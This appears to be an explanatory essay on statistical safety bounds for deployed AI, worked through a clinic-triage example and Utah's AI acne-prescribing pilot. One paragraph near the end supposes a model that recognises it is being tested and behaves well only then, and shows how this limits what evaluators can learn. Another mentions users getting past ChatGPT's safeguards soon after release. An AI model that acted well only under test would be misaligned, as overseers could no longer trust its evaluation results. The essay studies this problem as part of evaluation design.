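Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, argue that one kind of guarantee can't be achieved. They use Littlestone's dimension, which is defined by a game in which a learner answers a series of yes-or-no questions and hears the right answer after each. The right answers follow one rule from a known list, and the dimension is the number of mistakes that even the best learner can't avoid in the worst case. They treat each safe reply as a rule, and each question asks whether a given token, or piece of text, belongs to that reply.

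Earlier work proved that, under a standard assumption about hard computing problems, no algorithm with a running time polynomial in the size of the list can approximate this dimension to within a constant factor for every list of rules. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that nobody can predict how many mistakes a model will make in a restricted reply. They see an advantage in this, because attackers can't predict it either.

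The mathematics is sound, but its premises fit deployed models poorly. The argument assumes a finite, explicit list of safe replies that contains the right one. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 replies of 100 tokens, so even a fast algorithm could be useless if the list included a large share of them. The hardness result is also about the worst possible list, so a particular list may be easy.

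A safety guarantee needs only an upper bound. Suppose there are a million rules and the learner always gives the answer that most of the remaining rules support. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of them, so the learner can't make more than 19. Calculating this limit doesn't require knowing the exact dimension.

Littlestone's dimension wouldn't provide a guarantee for a real model anyway. It gives the worst-case number of mistakes for the best possible learner, and a language model may do worse. Any departure from one ideal reply counts as a mistake, so a harmless synonym can count as much as a dangerous instruction. An evaluator can still estimate how often a model gives harmful replies by testing it, since a test-set bound doesn't use the dimension. The supposed advantage is also doubtful, because an attacker doesn't have to predict the number of mistakes and only needs to find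 one prompt that works.

### What happens to the five premises

Spelda and Stritecky present an argument about limits, not a guarantee. The table shows how this section's four guarantees affect the premises from the first section.

| Approach | Premises it removes | Premises it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | 1 (the developer adjusts the system until it meets the target, if any setting can) | 2 (exchangeability), 3 (the loss must measure harm), 4 and 5 |
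| Guaranteed Safe AI | 2 and 4 (a proof can cover every input that the world model allows) | 1 (someone must find the proof), 3 (as the specification) and 5 (errors in the world model accumulate) |
| Bayesian bounds on harm | 2 and 4 (the bound applies to each action, even if the data shift) | 1 (the bound may be too high to permit anything), 3 and 5 |
| Disinterested predictor | 2 and 4 (the theorem concerns harm over a whole deployment) | 1 (nobody can compute C or R), 3 (people must specify the harm) and 5 (small risks must not add up) |

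Each approach that removes premise 2 assumes instead that the world model is accurate, that the true theory is among the candidates, or that the data are enough to reveal the danger. These assumptions can be harder to check than premise 2. An evaluator can test premise 2 by labelling a few hundred cases from deployment, but she has no comparable way to find out whether the true theory is among the candidates.

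## Deciding on a deployment with a bound in hand

Suppose a chain of clinics is considering triage model A for the million adults it treats each year, 1% of whom are urgent. Nurses do the job now, and a large audit has found that they send 3% of urgent patients to the routine queue and 2% of routine patients to the urgent one. On 10,000 fresh test cases, the model missed one of 100 urgent patients and misplaced 99 of 9,900 routine ones, so the exact bound on its error rate is just under 1.2%. The chain can get from this number to a decision in five steps:

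1. State the bound as a claim about a particular model, population and loss, with its confidence.
2. List the ways the system could do harm, and estimate a range for the exposure, failure rate and cost of each.
3. Write down the evidence for each estimate, and mark the ones that rest on judgement.
4. Find the unknown that could change the decision, and spend the testing effort there.
5. Before release, set limits on use, human checks and conditions for withdrawal.

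### From a bound to a table of harms

The full claim is that version 3 of the model, with its current instructions and cut-off, sends fewer than 1.2% of adults to a different queue from the one a physician would choose. The claim holds at 95% confidence for adults from the same distribution as last year's records.

Putting it this way exposes several gaps. A later version of the model has no bound until the chain tests it. The records contain no children, although the clinics also expect to treat 50,000 of them a year. The loss treats both kinds of error alike, so the chain needs a separate bound for each, about 4.7% for urgent patients and 1.2% for routine ones. (Each has 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90%.)

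The table covers steps two and three, using the costs from the first section. In the first two rows, the failure rate ranges from the rate in the test to its 95% limit.

| Harm | Exposure per year | Failure rate | Cost of each failure | Expected harm per year | Evidence for the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent adult sent to the routine queue | 10,000 | 1–4.7% | 100 | 10,000–47,000 | 100 test cases |
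| Routine adult sent to the urgent queue | 990,000 | 1–1.2% | 1 | 9,900–11,700 | 9,900 test cases |
| Urgent child sent to the routine queue | 500 | 1–100% | 100 | 500–50,000 | Judgement |
| Faulty update sends every adult to the routine queue | 12 updates | 0.1–5% | 2,740–82,200 | 33–49,300 | Judgement |

The last row assumes that a faulty update would miss about 27 urgent patients a day until somebody noticed, which could take one to thirty days.

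Even the tested rows depend on judgement. The chain assumes that next year's patients will resemble last year's, which it could check by labelling a few hundred new cases. It also assumes that the physicians' labels are right. If the physicians failed to recognise some urgent patients, both rows are wrong. The penalty of 100 for a missed urgent patient is a value judgement that testing cannot settle.

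### Where to spend the testing effort

At these costs, the nurses do 300 × 100 + 19,800 = 49,800 units of harm a year. The best estimate for the model is 19,900. But at the upper ends of the first two rows, the model would do 58,700, so the test hasn't shown that it does less harm than the nurses.

The range for routine patients is only 1,800 units wide, so more precision there would be worth little. The miss rate among urgent adults is the unknown that could reverse the decision, and its break-even point is about 3.8%. Another 10,000 random cases with the same results would lower the bound on that rate only to 3.1%. If the chain instead tests the model on 300 patients already known to have been urgent, and the model misses three, the bound is 2.6%.

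That would also settle the argument about values, because a model with a miss rate below the nurses' 3% and a routine error rate below their 2% is better whether a missed urgent patient is as bad as 100 routine errors or 1,000. But the chain can't count on this outcome. If the true miss rate is 1%, a test of 300 has about a 65% chance of giving a bound below 3%, and a 92% chance of giving one below the break-even point.

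The chain has easier ways than testing to deal with the other two unknowns. It can leave children to the nurses for now, which removes the third row. Nobody can test an update that doesn't exist yet, but the chain can set an alarm for any day when model A sends fewer than 25 adults to the urgent queue. The model normally sends about 54 a day, so the alarm would almost never go off by chance, and it would catch the faulty update on its first day. This lowers the upper end of the last row from 49,300 units to about 1,600.

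### Conditions for withdrawal

The chain also needs a way to notice if the model starts missing more urgent patients. Randomly auditing the routine queue would be very inefficient, because only about one patient in 9,800 there is a missed urgent case. It makes more sense to follow up patients who come back or are admitted to hospital within a few days. If this finds every miss, there should be about eight a month with model A, and 25 with a model no better than the nurses. A rule to withdraw the model after more than 16 misses in a month would be triggered by chance less than 1% of the time, and would detect a rise to the nurses' level within a month about 96% of the time.

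Whether it makes sense to withdraw a model after a single failure depends on how common the harm is. Kaur calculates how much one harmful answer in 520 prompts should change an evaluator's mind. If the evaluator suspects a harm rate of 1% and would accept 0.5%, one failure is evidence for the lower rate, because at the higher rate she should have seen about five. If she suspects 0.01% and would accept 0.005%, one failure nearly doubles the odds on the higher rate. When the acceptable rate is half the suspected rate, one failure is evidence for the higher rate only if the suspected rate is below about 0.27%. A single-failure rule therefore suits rare, severe harms much better than common ones. The chain should agree on such rules before release, since it will be harder to withdraw the model once the nurses have other jobs.

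### Low stakes and high stakes

All of this works only if the chain can correct the model before it does too much damage. In *Low-stakes alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the system's decisions, and care only about its average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

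His formal version has three quantities. ρ is the most that one decision can change the outcome if every later decision is a good one. k is the number of decisions the system makes before it can learn from a given one, and T is the total number of decisions. The goal is for the system's total shortfall, compared with one that behaves as intended, to be at most a constant times

ρ × k × √T

The average shortfall per decision then shrinks as T grows. To argue that training can achieve this, Christiano replaces the system's decisions with good ones, one at a time. The total shortfall is the sum of the losses each decision causes when all later ones are good, so each term is a loss on an input that really occurred. For convex losses, where training can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best, the standard training method provably keeps the sum within the limit. He offers only a heuristic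 argument for neural networks, whose losses aren't convex. He also assumes at first that someone can measure exactly how good each decision was.

In this setting premise 4 holds by definition, and quick correction replaces premise 2. When the inputs change, the system does badly for a while and then adapts. If a new booking system doubled model A's error rate on routine patients for a month, the extra harm would be about 825 units, or 4% of the model's yearly total. A bound on average error, together with monitoring, is good enough for this kind of risk.

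It's harder to use the formula itself as a guarantee. The loss from T decisions is at most ρ × T anyway, so with a constant of 1 the formula's limit is informative only if T is greater than k². If the chain retrains its model monthly, k is about 82,000 patients, and T would have to exceed 6.7 billion. The formula still shows that a developer can lower the stakes by reducing either the damage from one decision or the delay before correction.

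Suppose the chain gives an AI agent permission to change medication orders at all its clinics. One wrong bulk edit could harm thousands of patients before anyone checked it. An average error rate of one in a million is little reassurance, since retraining the agent afterwards doesn't help the patients it has already harmed. By the rule of three, establishing that rate would also take three million trials without a failure. The chain would do better to forbid bulk edits, or to hold each one for an hour so that a pharmacist can cancel it. With that delay, the agent might count as low-stakes.

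Missed urgent patients are a harder case, because death is irreversible and someone who thinks one avoidable death is too many will not call triage low-stakes. But the nurses miss 300 urgent patients a year, so rejecting the model would not prevent such deaths either.

Christiano thinks low-stakes settings can still be dangerous. He describes a world in which no single decision matters much, but things get worse through many small steps that people don't understand. Correction works only if somebody can recognise a bad outcome, which hospitals couldn't always do with sepsis. Christiano roughly divides the alignment problem into the low-stakes part and "handling catastrophes", and says nobody quite knows how to formulate the second.

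### Staged release: Utah's acne prescriptions

On 5 October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an app from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults. Supervision decreases in stages, according to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026). Two physicians must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, the app prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. After that, physicians review only a sample of cases and every case involving a side effect or a referral to a clinician. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the sample reviews as weekly, while ABC News reports that physicians review 10% of prescriptions each month.

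If the app made no errors in 100 patients, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. With no errors in 500, it could be as high as about 0.6%. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) says that the company needs only 95% agreement between the app and the physicians to move to the next stage of the pilot. The app would pass with five disagreements in 100, and the true rate of disagreement could then be as high as 10%. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the app's recommendations before the pilot. Even if the true rate of agreement were exactly 96%, the app would fail the 95% test on its first 100 patients about one time in five by chance.

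Some disagreement is normal between physicians too. In an earlier Utah pilot, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* reports that reviewers agreed with the system as often as with one another. The state also looked at each disagreement and found that the risks were generally mild. That finding is more useful than the agreement rate, which counts a slightly different cream the same as a dangerous one.

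The acne pilot has stricter rules for serious mistakes. The app must miss no "hard stops", which are reasons a patient doesn't qualify for the drug, and no patient may have a serious adverse event. Zero failures is weak evidence of safety when few patients have been exposed to the risk. If 5 of the first 100 patients have a hard stop and the app catches all five, it could still miss up to 45% of such patients. If it catches all 25 among 500 patients, that upper limit falls to about 11%. Nolla could lower it to 1%, without putting anyone at risk, by testing the app on 300 invented patients with hard stops, provided the app catches them all.

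The first two stages should reveal common problems, such as an app that often misjudges how severe acne is, or a treatment that irritates the skin of one patient in ten. They would probably miss a serious reaction that affects one patient in 1,000, since there is a 61% chance that none of 500 patients would have it. The stages can be as short as four and eight weeks, so harms that take longer to develop may not show up. Reviewers may also miss a disease that looks like acne in photographs if they have only the photographs the app used.

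The third stage is weaker at finding mistakes that patients don't notice. If reviewers check a random tenth of prescriptions and ten contain such mistakes, there is a 35% chance that they check none of the ten. August AI, which has approval for a separate pilot on refills of long-term medicines, has a similar problem because its list covers many kinds of drug. According to the Hindustan Times' *Utah tests AI prescribing, should India pay attention?*, its reviewers must keep checking at least 5% of prescriptions in each class of medicine. This prevents them from overlooking a rare class altogether, but they may check only five refills in a class of 100.

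Acne patients are safer than you might infer from these numbers because the app can prescribe only a limited set of medicines. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that there are eight, all applied to the skin, and that the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. The pilot excludes isotretinoin, an oral acne drug that can cause severe birth defects.

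Suppose irritated skin counts as 1 unit of harm and a severe birth defect as 10,000. With creams that can only irritate the skin, a 3% failure rate means at most 0.03 units of harm per patient, and 100 patients without a failure are enough to support that limit. For a drug that could cause the birth defect, the company would need a failure rate below 3 in a million to support the same limit, and so a million patients without a failure. The list also works for every patient, including those unlike anyone in the first 500, so it doesn't depend on premise 2.

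The list can't limit every harm. If a patient's spots are a symptom of another illness, a cream won't help, and she may wait months before seeing a doctor. Some patients shouldn't use even the listed medicines. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* notes that the pilot excludes people who are pregnant or have a weakened immune system, so their safety depends on the app screening them out. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, doubts that AI tools can meet the standards they would need to practise medicine alone, but that objection is much stronger for medicine in general than for prescribing eight creams.

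### Safety cases and dependent evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers of powerful AI systems should have to provide one with quantitative guarantees, because tests alone can miss serious weaknesses. They point out that users found ways round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation.

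The evidence on the Utah pilot shows how the parts of such a case fit together. The main claim would be that the app is acceptably safe for treating eligible adults from the list for a year. That claim needs at least four supporting claims.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The listed medicines do little harm to eligible adults | Decades of clinical use | An unusual reaction, or an untreated illness |
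| The app turns away ineligible patients | Screening questions and a record of hard stops | Wrong answers from patients |
| The app's choices are about as good as physicians' | Agreement before and during the pilot | A mistake that physicians share |
| Somebody notices harm and acts on it | Check-ins, reviews and reports to the state | Slow or unreported harms |

A generalisation bound can support the third claim, and the second if the test includes enough ineligible patients. It has no bearing on the other two. The argument depends on all four claims. If each has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 20%.

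Backup measures can reduce the number of errors that lead to harm. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if each of two redundant components fails at most once in n times, and their failures are independent, both fail at most once in n² times. Suppose the app's screening misses 10% of ineligible patients and a later check by a pharmacist also misses 10%. If the misses are independent, 1% of ineligible patients get past both checks. But if half of each check's misses are patients who don't know that they're pregnant, both checks miss those same patients. Even if the other misses are independent, 5.3% of ineligible patients then get through.

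An evaluator can make the same mistake with test results. Suppose a safe model is nine times as likely as an unsafe one to pass a test. If she starts at even odds, a pass raises her probability that the model is safe to 90%. If the model passes a second, independent test of the same strength, she can multiply the odds by nine again and reach nearly 99%. If the second test is only the first one reworded, she should stay near 90%. In Utah, the company says it tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. If the reviewers in those cases and in the pilot rely on the same kind of photograph, the two sets of results share a weakness, however many patients they include.

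Kaur describes a more worrying version, in which a model recognises that it is being tested and follows a single policy of behaving well throughout. All the test results then depend on that one policy, which limits how much an evaluator can learn from them. Suppose there's a 20% chance that an unsafe model would do this and pass every test. Even if a safe model always passes, it is at most five times as likely as an unsafe one to produce a perfect record. An evaluator who starts at even odds that the model is safe can't become more than about 83% confident that it is, however many tests it passes.

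The remedy is to look for evidence that would fail for different reasons. HealthDay reports that a physician chosen by Utah's medical licensing board oversees the prescription reviews, and Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the state has recruited outside evaluators for its health pilots. These arrangements reduce dependence on the company's own judgement, but they do less to address mistakes that most physicians would make from the same photographs.

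### How much attention bounds deserve

Dalrymple and colleagues see theory as one of several sources of quantitative evidence for a safety case. A rigorous account of how networks generalise might let evaluators extend results from a limited test to a wider range of situations. If developers had to provide numbers, society could set a limit on how often harm of a given size may occur each year. But they accept that deploying a system can make conditions differ from those in which it was tested. For example, people might start driving more aggressively around driverless cars once they get used to them.

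Others think the effort should go elsewhere. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds prefers threat modelling but would keep formal methods in a portfolio. He objects mainly to exaggerated claims for them. He is discussing proofs about AI systems in general, but the same objection applies to a bound if a developer presents it as proof of safety. A post on Anthropic's alignment blog argues that researchers are unlikely to gain a deep enough understanding of AI safety in time, but that developers can probably "muddle through" to a good outcome without one.

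In the triage example, each side is right about part of the table. Listing the threats identified those from the children and the faulty update, which no bound on adult patients would have done. But the chain needed a bound to find out whether its model misses fewer urgent patients than its nurses do, and 300 labelled cases were enough to provide one. Tightening the overall bound of 1.2% further wouldn't change the decision, while the daily alarm removes up to 48,000 units of expected harm a year.
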